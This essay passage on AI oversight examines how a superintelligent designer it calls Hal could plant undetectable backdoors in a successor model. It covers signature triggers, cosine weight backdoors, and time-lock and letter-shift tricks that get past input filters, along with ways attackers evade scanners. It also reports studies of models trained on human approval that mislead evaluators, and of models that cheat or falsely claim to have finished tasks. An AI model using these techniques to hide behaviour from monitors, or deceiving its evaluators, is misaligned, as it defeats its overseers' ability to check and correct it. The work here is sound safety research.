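But a hostile designer can make the failure as rare as it likes. Suppose the design misbehaves only when its input contains one particular string of 128 bits, about as long as 16 characters of text. There are 2^128 such strings, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A trillion random tests every second since the Big Bang would have had only about one chance in 800 million of finding the trigger.

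A simple trigger of this kind has two weaknesses. Someone reading the code might notice the comparison with a strange string, and anyone who sees the trigger in use can copy it. Cryptography can prevent the copying, and in some cases it can also hide the trigger from someone reading the code.

### A signature as the trigger

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and rejections. The company could secretly sell applicants a service that tells them which small details to change, such as the last few digits of the amount they request, to guarantee approval.

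The company can do this with a digital signature, which normally shows who wrote a message. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature for each message. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many other signed messages.

The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as those last digits, as its possible signature. For an honest application the signature is almost certainly invalid, so the classifier decides as usual. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier and approves the loan.

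Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works with any classifier if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. Testers who can only submit inputs and see the answers can't feasibly find a single input on which the original classifier and the backdoored one differ. Seeing some doctored applications doesn't help them produce another, because each needs its own signature.

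Even testers who can see the weights can't find such an input, but they might notice the signature checker. The company could try to disguise it. Some signature checkers fit into a neural network only four layers deep, so one could sit inside a larger network without making it much bigger. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes such an attack on an image classifier. The attacker hides a message and its signature in the picture, and a valid signature switches the output to the attacker's choice.

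### A backdoor in the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some networks, inspectors can't detect a backdoor even with the complete weights and training data. One type has a single hidden layer whose units each compute a cosine from the input using fixed random numbers. Training sets only the weight of each cosine in a sum, and the classifier answers yes if the sum is positive and no if it is negative.

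A malicious trainer otherwise follows this procedure exactly, but draws the random numbers from a special source that builds a secret direction into them. Moving an input slightly in that direction shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. Suppose the weighted cosines for an input are 0.9, −0.4 and 0.3, which total 0.8. After the shift they are about −0.9, 0.4 and −0.3, which total −0.8, so the model's answer changes from yes to no.

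Nobody without the secret can feasibly tell these numbers from ordinary random ones, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard. A similar backdoor for another common type of unit relies on the difficulty of finding a group of nodes, all connected to one another, that someone has hidden in a large random graph. Unlike the signature backdoor, the cosine backdoor is easy to steal, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and apply the difference to any other input.

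The encrypted box relied on lattice problems being too hard for Hal. Hiding a backdoor this way only requires them to be too hard for the people inspecting Hal's design, which is much more likely. The worst case for the keepers would be if Hal could break this kind of encryption and people couldn't, because Hal could then escape the box and they couldn't find the backdoor.

These proofs cover networks with one hidden layer of fixed random numbers, and nobody has proved the same for a large language model trained in the usual way. But Hal might be able to choose which kind of network to hand over. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) combines digital signatures with obfuscation, which scrambles a program while preserving what it does. This produces a backdoor that inspectors can't detect in the scrambled network and observers can't copy.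 Keepers could refuse any design that Hal had scrambled, but ordinary network weights are already very hard to read.

The keepers could defeat the cosine backdoor by supplying the random numbers themselves and making Hal prove that it followed the training procedure. Repeating the training with Hal's numbers wouldn't work, because it would reproduce the same weights, backdoor included. But Goldwasser and colleagues note that supplying the numbers helps much less when the trainer also provides the expertise, and the keepers want Hal's help because they don't know how to train a safe successor.

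They also can't count on further training to remove a backdoor. Any network can have a version that is about the same size and one layer deeper, gives the same answers, and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that with a classifier from an untrusted source, "the risks associated with a potential planted backdoor must be assumed."

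### Catching the trigger in use

People who can't find a backdoor in advance might still recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, who proposed Hal, studies this as a game with Hilton and colleagues in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024).

1. The attacker chooses an honest function, such as a loan classifier, and the distribution its inputs come from.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs to be the trigger.
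3. The attacker alters the function so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger. The alteration may affect only a small fraction of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can usually win if the alteration affects a much smaller fraction of inputs than one divided by the VC dimension of the type of function. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions of that type can label yes or no in every possible combination.

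Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the attacker can alter one input in a million. The defender takes about 200,000 random inputs, records the function's answers, and learns a new function from them. These examples have about an 80% chance of including no altered answers. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples, then compares each new function's answer on the suspicious input with the original function's answer. If most of them differ from the original, the defender raises the alarm. With enough repetitions, the defender is provably right more than 99.8% of the time.

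However, the general version of this method takes exponential time, so it is impractical for large models. Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defence works for ordinary programs in general. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that an attacker can obfuscate a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs the result came from.

They found a very fast defence for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If every input is equally likely, only one in a billion reaches any particular answer 30 questions deep. A tree with 1,000 possible answers therefore sends at most one input in a million that far. A rare backdoor has to be deep in the tree, since otherwise too many inputs would reach it, so the defender can count the questions and flag any input that needs unusually many.

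This is a good example of a defence based on how a design reaches its answer. Christiano and colleagues hope to find more defences of this kind for more complicated systems, but they have few examples so far.

The defender also has an easier task in the game than against Hal, because the trigger is chosen at random, and only after the attacker has chosen the honest function. Without this rule, the defence would fail. Hal could choose the trigger first and design the whole successor around it, and there might never have been an honest version to recover. The keepers would also have to be able to stop the successor when the alarm went off.

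### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor you can't detect to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. Suppose it wrongly says that 7 + 8 is 42. The user can avoid that question by picking a random number, say 31, and asking for 7 + 31 and 8 − 31. The program returns 38 and 77 (−23 + 100). The user then asks for 38 + 77 and gets 15, which is correct. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common result.

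Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to models with malicious errors. To find the answer for one input, they run the model on other inputs that each look like an ordinary random input, then combine the outputs. If the model is accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs, a backdoor affecting only a few can't do much damage.

The method assumes nothing about the model except that it is accurate, which people can test. But the correct answers must follow a pattern that lets people combine them. The proofs cover answers that are close to a linear formula, a polynomial, or certain other functions such as shallow decision trees. Nobody knows of a similar pattern in what a good superintelligence would do. If someone asked the successor how to run a hospital, combining its answers about a thousand other hospitals wouldn't produce the right one.

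Another defence adds random noise to each input and averages the answers to try to destroy the trigger. This fails if the backdoor also covers all the inputs near the trigger, which Hal could easily arrange.

### Why a filter may not help

The keepers might put a filter in front of the successor to block any possible trigger. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail when the filter has much less computing power than the system it protects.

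An attacker can hide a harmful instruction from a filter by using a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The attacker puts the instruction in the puzzle and uses the puzzle in place of the random choices that go into writing an innocent prompt. The model has time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction. If secure time-lock puzzles exist, a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

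Ball and colleagues prove only that some models have this weakness, so their theorem doesn't show that today's chatbots have it. But Hal would need only one such model and could design it.

The theorem about filters on a model's output holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies where harm is so hard to recognise that judging an answer could take far longer than writing it. For example, a business plan in which nothing looks wrong might lead a company to turn away certain customers.

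They also tested two real filters on 1,097 prompts designed to get harmful answers. Llama Guard let 34% through. When the researchers replaced each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, so that HELP became KHOS, it let 88% through. ShieldGemma went from 79% to 92%. The letter substitution exploits the same difference in effort between the filter and the model as a time-lock puzzle does, though it isn't a real one.

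Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't depend only on filters outside the model, and that auditors need access to its weights. That seems right, but the cosine backdoor shows that even that access may not be enough.

### Scanners for language models

Researchers have made progress in 2026 at finding backdoors in language models. People trained almost all of these backdoors into the models using examples, because cryptographic backdoors are still mostly theoretical.

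Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works without advance information about the trigger or what it does. The scanner relies on three traits of backdoored models. Their attention to the trigger is unusual, regardless of the rest of the prompt. They tend to reproduce some of the training examples used to implant the backdoor. Part of the trigger is also often enough to activate the backdoor, which makes the trigger much easier to find.

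According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was less reliable when the response could vary, as when a trigger makes a model write insecure code. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters and doesn't present it as a complete defence.

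A signature wouldn't have the properties that help the scanner most, because half a valid signature does nothing and nobody has to train a model on examples of it.

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. They tested a list of about 24,000 strings and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, and Hal's keepers wouldn't know which string to include. Methods that searched without such a list never found the trigger, and usually found some other string that made the model misbehave.

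Hughes and colleagues think the most worrying triggers depend on a model recognising its situation rather than on particular words, and they haven't tested triggers of that kind. For example, a successor might wait until it controlled most of the world's power stations. Nobody could put that condition on a list of strings or safely test it.

Another approach compares the suspect model with a trusted one. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a copy of the trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The copy never learns the backdoor, so it should differ most from the suspect on the trigger and related prompts.

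One of their test models quotes Voldemort whenever a user is obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. Prompts that set off this behaviour scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while similar prompts that didn't set it off scored about 4. A backdoor that needed two conditions at once was harder to detect, scoring about 7. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained models to evade the method, and found that they couldn't hide a backdoor without weakening it. But the method needs a trusted model that can imitate the suspect, and if the keepers had a trusted model as capable as Hal's successor, they wouldn't need Hal.

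*LoRAScan* (2026) checks a running model's prompts for triggers that activate backdoors in the small add-ons people use to adapt models. It rejected 98.5% of 12,475 prompts with triggers and accepted 96.6% of the same number of clean ones. That would stop most attacks, but Hal might need only one of the nearly 190 triggers that got through.

A scanner that works on ordinary backdoors can also fail completely when the attacker knows about it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. Khilar then tested an attacker who kept the training from changing the part of the model that the scanner reads, and filled that part with misleading changes instead. The scanner found none of these 16 backdoors. In the eight models where the misleading changes were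 random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

These scanners are worth using on models from ordinary suppliers, many of whom won't know how to evade them. A clean result is much weaker evidence that a design from Hal has no backdoor, because Hal could run every published scanner on the design before handing it over.

### What a proof adds

A proof can cover every input, including those that nobody will ever test. If the keepers have a complete specification of what a sorting program should output, a valid proof that the program meets it rules out any trigger that would make the output wrong, however long the trigger is and however well Hal has hidden it.

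The proof still covers only behaviour that the specification mentions, such as the sorted output. Dual_EC is a more awkward case because the standard itself contained the weakness. Engineers could have correctly proved that their software followed the standard, and the weakness would have remained. To rule it out, they would have needed to prove that nobody could predict the output, and whoever chose the constants might have known that this was false.

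People often can't write a complete specification for a neural network. Nobody has a formal definition of a fraudulent loan application or a picture of a cat, so people train networks to recognise them. Researchers instead prove narrower properties, for example that a small change to a particular picture won't change the network's answer.

Even these proofs are difficult. Many networks use units that output 0 when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. For example, a network might have two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One unit receives x − y, another receives y − x, and the network adds their outputs. The total is at most 1, because the units can't both output more than 0 at once. A quick estimate that treats the units separately only shows that the total is at most 2, since each unit can output up to 1. To prove the bound of 1, a verifier can consider the cases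 where x is larger and where y is larger separately.

Two units need only two cases here, but each extra unit can double the number. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of small networks for preventing aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 such units, which in principle can be on or off in about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Good verifiers rule out most of these in large groups, but in the worst case the number left to check still grows very quickly as units are added.

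Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams, 16 regular sets of problems and nine additional ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition again compared the tools' speed and how well they cope with larger networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

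Past competitions have included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but the properties to be proved concerned small changes to particular pictures. A proof of that kind doesn't rule out a trigger in a different picture. Nobody has proved anything close to "this model never tries to deceive its users" for a large language model, and nobody knows how to state that claim formally.

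Goldwasser and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that better verifiers will solve the problem. Suppose an honest training method produces classifiers that small changes to the input never fool. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method's classifiers, no efficient verifier can approve the honest classifiers and reject the backdoored ones, because such a verifier would detect the backdoor.

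But that argument is about verifiers that have to work alone, and the keepers can make Hal supply the proof. They can reject any design that arrives without a valid proof that small changes to its input never fool it. Hal can't prove this for a classifier with this kind of backdoor, because it would be false, so the keepers don't have to find the backdoor themselves. This is the best reason to ask for a proof instead of relying on inspection.

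We don't know how often Hal could comply. A network that Hal designed honestly might be safe but have no proof short enough to check, and the keepers would then reject it along with the bad ones. They could ask Hal to build the successor from ordinary code, which is much easier to reason about, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence can be built that way.

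## Whether people can check an explanation

People can only ask for a proof of something they can state formally, and much of the alignment problem hasn't been stated formally. The superintelligence's keepers could instead ask it for an explanation in ordinary language. They would read it, argue about it, and build a successor AI only if it convinced them. No program would check the explanation, so the check would be only as reliable as the readers' judgment.

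### The textbook

In the 2010 discussion of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, one commenter suggested a textbook with exercises. The commenter saw no realistic prospect of a program that could recognise a friendly AI, but thought such a book could still communicate the solution to a philosophical problem.

The book could go wrong by manipulating its readers or by teaching them a theory with one false step.

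The commenter expected the first objection and proposed a defence in which the first readers would write their own textbook for a second group, who would write another for a third. A trick that depended on Hal's exact wording might not survive the rewriting. The reply, apparently from Christiano, was that a book that could control its readers could also make them write an equally harmful book for the next group.

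Each of them is probably right about a different kind of manipulation. Rewriting would break a trick that relied on a particular phrase or diagram, but it wouldn't remove an appealing false idea, because readers who believed it would put it in their own books. Another commenter compared this to the way religious texts win followers.

Someone else suggested trying the book on a few volunteers. If it damaged them, other people could notice and isolate them, since the volunteers would still have only ordinary intelligence. This might catch a book that drives its readers mad, but not one that leaves them sane and well informed but mistaken about one thing.

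A well-known false proof shows how little a false step needs to stand out. Let a and b both equal 1.

1. Since a = b, it follows that a² = ab.
2. Subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b².
3. Factoring both sides gives (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b).
4. Dividing both sides by a − b gives a + b = b, so 2 = 1.

The mistake is in the last step, which divides by a − b, and a − b is zero. Students usually find it because they know that 2 isn't 1 and keep looking. If a similar mistake led to the conclusion that a successor would never deceive its operators, readers couldn't tell from the conclusion that something was wrong, and they would want the conclusion to be true.

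One commenter wouldn't have trusted such a textbook even from well-meaning human experts. The commenter thought the hard part was choosing the axioms, not proving the theorems. Readers could follow every step correctly and do all the exercises without noticing that the book started from a wrong assumption about what people value.

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* describes a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains the simple ideas that turned out to work in practice. He thinks people who had this book could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, so he doesn't think the solution is beyond human understanding.

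He compares the missing ideas to a discovery about neural networks. For decades, most networks used units that had an S-shaped response curve, and networks with many layers of them were hard to train. A far simpler unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs, works much better. A researcher who read this in 1990 could have confirmed it by training one network of each kind.

The book from the future would deserve trust because its authors had learned from a century of trial and error and had no reason to lie. Hal's readers couldn't assume either about Hal.

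### Whether judging is easier than inventing

Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's edition of the essay that people can't inspect the output of a very capable AI and tell whether its consequences will be good. He relies on three premises. The AI considers options that people don't. Its output affects the real world, which people only partly understand. And a plan that people couldn't have made themselves must use something the AI knows and they don't.

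He is mainly interested in "pivotal acts", actions large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He claims that if an AI output could achieve this, people could not check it before using it. In his view, if people can foresee everything an AI's plan will do, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field.

His example is an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could study a correct design and still not see why cold air would come out, because the machine relies on physical laws they didn't know.

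People can often check what a machine does without knowing how it works, provided that the effect appears quickly and the test is safe. Someone who doesn't understand an air conditioner can still build one and feel the air. The effects people don't think to look for are a bigger problem. Around 1930, manufacturers began to fill refrigerators with CFCs, new chemicals chosen because they didn't burn or poison anyone. The engineers understood their machines very well and nobody was trying to deceive them, but it was 1974 before chemists warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer.

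Yudkowsky's premise about the world seems right, but his premise about hidden knowledge doesn't rule out every useful check. In chess, for example, if a computer announces checkmate in two moves, a beginner can confirm it by trying every reply. But if the computer gives up a rook for an advantage 30 moves later, the beginner can only trust it or play on and see. Playing on is harmless in chess, but the keepers can't try out a superintelligent successor as safely.

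Christiano replied in June 2022, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He called Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in nearly every field of research and development people find it much easier to verify a result than to produce it. He said he was giving most of his disagreements without much argument, and on this point he appealed only to experience.

Much experience suggests that checking work is often easier than producing it. Engineers can measure how long a battery lasts even if they could never have invented it. Mathematicians often need only a few weeks to follow a proof that took its author years.

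However, much of this verification consists of testing, and Christiano agrees that testing may not be enough here. He says elsewhere in the post that people usually solve technical problems by fixing their failures, but companies will probably be able to make valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may not have to solve it until it is too late.

Christiano also had a different sort of AI in mind. He expects AI systems to improve gradually and to become useful for alignment research well before they are catastrophically dangerous. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people would have very little chance of staying in control if they had incredibly powerful unaligned AIs running on a server farm, which is much closer to Hal's case. His reply is a good reason to use early AI systems as research assistants, but it gives little reason to trust a textbook from Hal.

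### The ignorant client

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a different case against outsourcing in March 2023. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

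Wentworth thinks that people who ask an AI to solve alignment will be like this client. They won't know which questions make sense or which answers are good. They also can't reliably pick a good expert, since that takes some expertise. Worst of all, they may not notice that they have failed, in which case they won't find out what went wrong and try again.

In Wentworth's main example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. The model only predicts what text would probably follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Their boss concludes that they can trust the answer. Everyone has been honest, but the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real failures to be more subtle than this.

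People often outsource work they don't understand. Most patients choose surgeons fairly well, even though they couldn't do the job themselves. They rely on licences, reputations, and the results of earlier operations, and other surgeons can spot bad work. But the keepers would have no earlier superintelligent successors to look at, and no independent experts as capable as Hal.

A review posted under Wentworth's essay defends the principle that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer argues that if this were mostly false, someone who had really solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone who hadn't, and public debate would be useless. The reviewer doesn't think we live in such a world.

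Bad arguments do often lose in the end in human debate, but it can take decades, and during that time critics can publish replies and run experiments. Human authors also aren't vastly better at arguing than all of their critics. The reviewer would outsource alignment research only slowly and with strong protection against superhuman deception. Nobody yet knows how to build that protection, and its absence is why Hal's keepers want to use the explanation.

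Wentworth's solution is for the client to learn more about alignment, and he thinks even partial knowledge helps. In his example, a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to notice the mistake.

The textbook is meant to provide this kind of knowledge, but Hal wrote it, so the keepers would learn which mistakes to look for from the author whose mistakes they need to catch. They would be in a much better position if they had studied alignment independently before opening the book. Human alignment research could therefore help people judge an AI's solution, even if the research never produced a solution itself.

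### Which kinds of work people can judge

Yudkowsky and Christiano both make general claims about checking. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that whether people can check an explanation depends on the kind of research.

Researchers can judge some work by a score. For example, they can count how often a model agrees with a user's false belief, and train it to do so less often. Other work is like ordinary science. People can't use a single number to judge whether an experiment was well designed or what its results mean, but they can run further experiments or check the mathematics. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a good record of judging this kind of work, and that it makes up a large part of alignment research.

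In what he calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue. His examples include philosophy and futurism, where disagreements persist much longer than in most sciences. He also includes some alignment research, such as identifying threats that nobody can test for yet. An overall argument that a new AI is safe is also partly conceptual, because somebody has to decide what to conclude from all the separate results.

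Hal's textbook would probably contain all of these. One chapter might claim that a training method halves the rate at which small models lie, which the keepers could check by training some small models and counting the lies. Another might claim that an AI with a certain structure will keep its goals after it becomes far more intelligent than people. The keepers could test that directly only by building the AI, and they are reading the book to find out whether building it is safe.

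People could ask Hal for theories that make predictions. Carlsmith points out that Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but people could still test its predictions. Testing predictions is a good way to expose honest mistakes, but it is less reliable if the theory's author knows which predictions people can test.

For example, suppose Hal claims that the formula n² + n + 41 always gives a prime number. The keepers try 0, 1 and 2 and get 41, 43 and 47, which are all prime. The formula keeps working for every whole number up to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. If the keepers could only test numbers below 40, they would have 40 successes and no failures. Similarly, Hal could choose a theory of alignment that was right about every AI weak enough to test and wrong about the successor.

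Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. In his example, a reader who can't follow the mathematics in a string theory textbook written by professors may still have good reason to believe it, because of what they know about professors and how universities train them. People depend more on this sort of evidence as the work gets harder for them to judge.

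The keepers know very little about Hal that would help. They could watch how it behaves on questions they can check, but it might behave well only on those. They could study its internal workings if they gave up the encrypted box, but Carlsmith notes that an AI might be able to manipulate its internal workings too.

He says that if people can't trust the process, their checks on the work itself have to compensate. He calls it very dangerous to get alignment research from AIs that are secretly working against people, and thinks people should first look for another plan. If people did it anyway, he would have them start with work they can test by experiment or check formally, use it to find ways of ruling out such behaviour in later AIs, and stop relying on the untrusted ones as soon as possible.

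Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about a more modest plan, which uses AIs about as good at alignment research as the best human experts, not superintelligences. These AIs could begin with experiments that people can judge. Some would test ways to help people judge conceptual work, such as breaking a hard question into easier ones or having AIs debate in front of a judge. This seems a much better use of AI than asking Hal for a textbook, because each step would use AIs that people had more reason to trust.

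### Honest mistakes that survive review

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that this more modest plan could also fail, even if the AIs are not secretly working against anyone.

One concern is that developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of. Suppose an AI that does research makes 100 kinds of mistake, and human reviewers can recognise 90 of them. Training removes those 90. The AI now makes far fewer mistakes, but the reviewers will miss all of the ones that remain, so they can't tell its flawed work from perfect work.

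An AI may also make mistakes unlike those reviewers are used to. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that designs a test for whether a model is secretly plotting, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the name and behave well. Human researchers would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

Even a set of papers with no mistakes can mislead people who combine them badly. Suppose an AI writes ten papers, each offering evidence that the AI's successor is safe and each with a one in five chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a one in five chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in five.

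Scientists have often corrected mistakes they shared. In the nineteenth century, physicists generally believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to give up the idea, and the mistake did little harm in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues fear that people who wrongly believe an AI is safe will run it before anyone discovers the error.

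Their paper offers an argument without experiments, so it doesn't show how often this would happen. It does show that the keepers' difficulty doesn't come only from Hal's motives, because training can leave behind mistakes that people miss. If Hal is hostile, it can choose to make such mistakes deliberately.

### How well people check long arguments

The best-known attempt to referee a very long proof concerned the Kepler conjecture. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement packs equal spheres more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with hundreds of pages of mathematics and a very large set of computer calculations.

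The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of 12 referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all the computer calculations. The journal published the paper in 2005.

Hales was not satisfied with this, so he started a project to write out the whole proof in a form that proof assistants could check. He and his collaborators finished in 2014. They found and repaired some mistakes in the original proof and confirmed that the theorem was true.

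The referees had therefore reached the right conclusion, and had been honest about how much they couldn't confirm. But the case tested them only against honest errors. Hales wanted the referees to find any mistakes, and he then spent more than a decade looking for them himself. A hostile author would have known which calculations the referees would never get to, and could have hidden an error there.

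In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who returned reports mentioned two of the eight on average, and about one in six mentioned none. They were working under ordinary conditions, and would surely have done better if the future of humanity had depended on it. But Godlee and colleagues were measuring how well people review papers, so they had no reason to make the weaknesses as hard to find as possible.

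Longer explanations are much harder to check. Suppose Hal's explanation came to ten million lines of argument and code, and no program could check it. At 100 lines an hour, one careful reading would take 100,000 hours, or 50 person-years at 2,000 hours a year.

Fifty reviewers could finish in a year, but each would have read only 2% of the work. One reviewer might accept a definition and another a claim that relies on it, even if the two are inconsistent. Any of the 1,225 pairs of reviewers might need to compare notes. Having a second person read every line would double the effort to 100 person-years. The keepers could demand a shorter explanation, but Hal would then choose what to leave out.

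Mathematicians now face a smaller version of this problem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). If a specialist needed one 40-hour week to referee each manuscript, all 722 would take more than 14 person-years.

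The Lean proofs greatly reduce this work, though somebody still has to confirm that each Lean statement matches the manuscript's claim. The warning concerns honest errors, but a hostile model could have put its false results among those without a formal proof.

### Training that misleads evaluators

Researchers have also measured whether AI systems learn to make people believe wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) studied the usual method of training a model on human approval. They asked people to judge answers the model gave before and after this training, with three to ten minutes for each.

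After the training, the evaluators were more likely to call the model's answers right, but the model was no more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long passage and by about 18 points on programming tasks.

The trained model had learned to support its wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try. The model had been rewarded for people's approval, and misleading them was one way to get it, although nobody had told it to do so.

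The evaluators had very little time and the models were much weaker than today's, so the exact figures are weak evidence about Hal's keepers. The direction of the result matters more because it is direct evidence for the mechanism that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which training on approval leaves the errors that people don't see.

Models still misreport their work in more recent tests that Bowkis and colleagues cite, in which Anthropic and OpenAI used programming tasks that have no solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time under its default settings, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The tests measured how often models cheat or lie, not how often people believe them. Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change as people give AI systems work that is harder to verify.

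Newer evidence also bears on the first objection to the textbook, that it could manipulate its readers. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Here the AI systems were deliberately trying to influence people. But persuading someone to donate is different from getting a false step past an expert who is looking for one, and persuasion doesn't have to involve deception. The result weakens the argument that a persuasive book can't be dangerous because it is only text. It doesn't support the more extreme idea that reading a page could take over someone's mind.

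None of these studies tested whether experts with months to look could find a technical error that a capable AI was trying to hide. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar experiment as future research, in which one team would instruct an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team would try to catch them with the help of AI. The keepers would learn much more from the results than from studies of honest mistakes, although an AI that people can safely use in such an experiment would still be much weaker than Hal.

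### Replacing the reader with a test

Chen, Wen and Kirchner avoided most of these problems in an August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by not asking people to judge the research. They had AI researchers built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to harmful requests.

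Each AI researcher read earlier work, proposed a method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five standard tests. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. For example, a method that raised a model's result on a test from 60% to 90% would close three quarters of the gap to 100%.

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores using the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, so the AI researchers couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark. The program also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

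The most useful check was a benchmark that the AI researchers never saw. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten kinds of bad behaviour. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the AI researchers worked with only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. This problem would probably be worse if people gave Hal a single measure of success.

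Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The AI researchers took 6.4 hours on average to do this, and starting from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The comparison was unequal. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well partly by luck. Chen and colleagues say they see the results as evidence that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison. The computing cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid each researcher.

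The AI researchers had to describe each method in a short paper before they saw its result, so they couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Another AI, also Claude Opus 4.8, compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the code did something materially different or used data from the tests. These precautions are meant to catch mistakes and shortcuts. The main results show that AI researchers can raise a score in a way that carries over to new tests, but not what would happen if an AI tried to pass off a harmful method as a good one.

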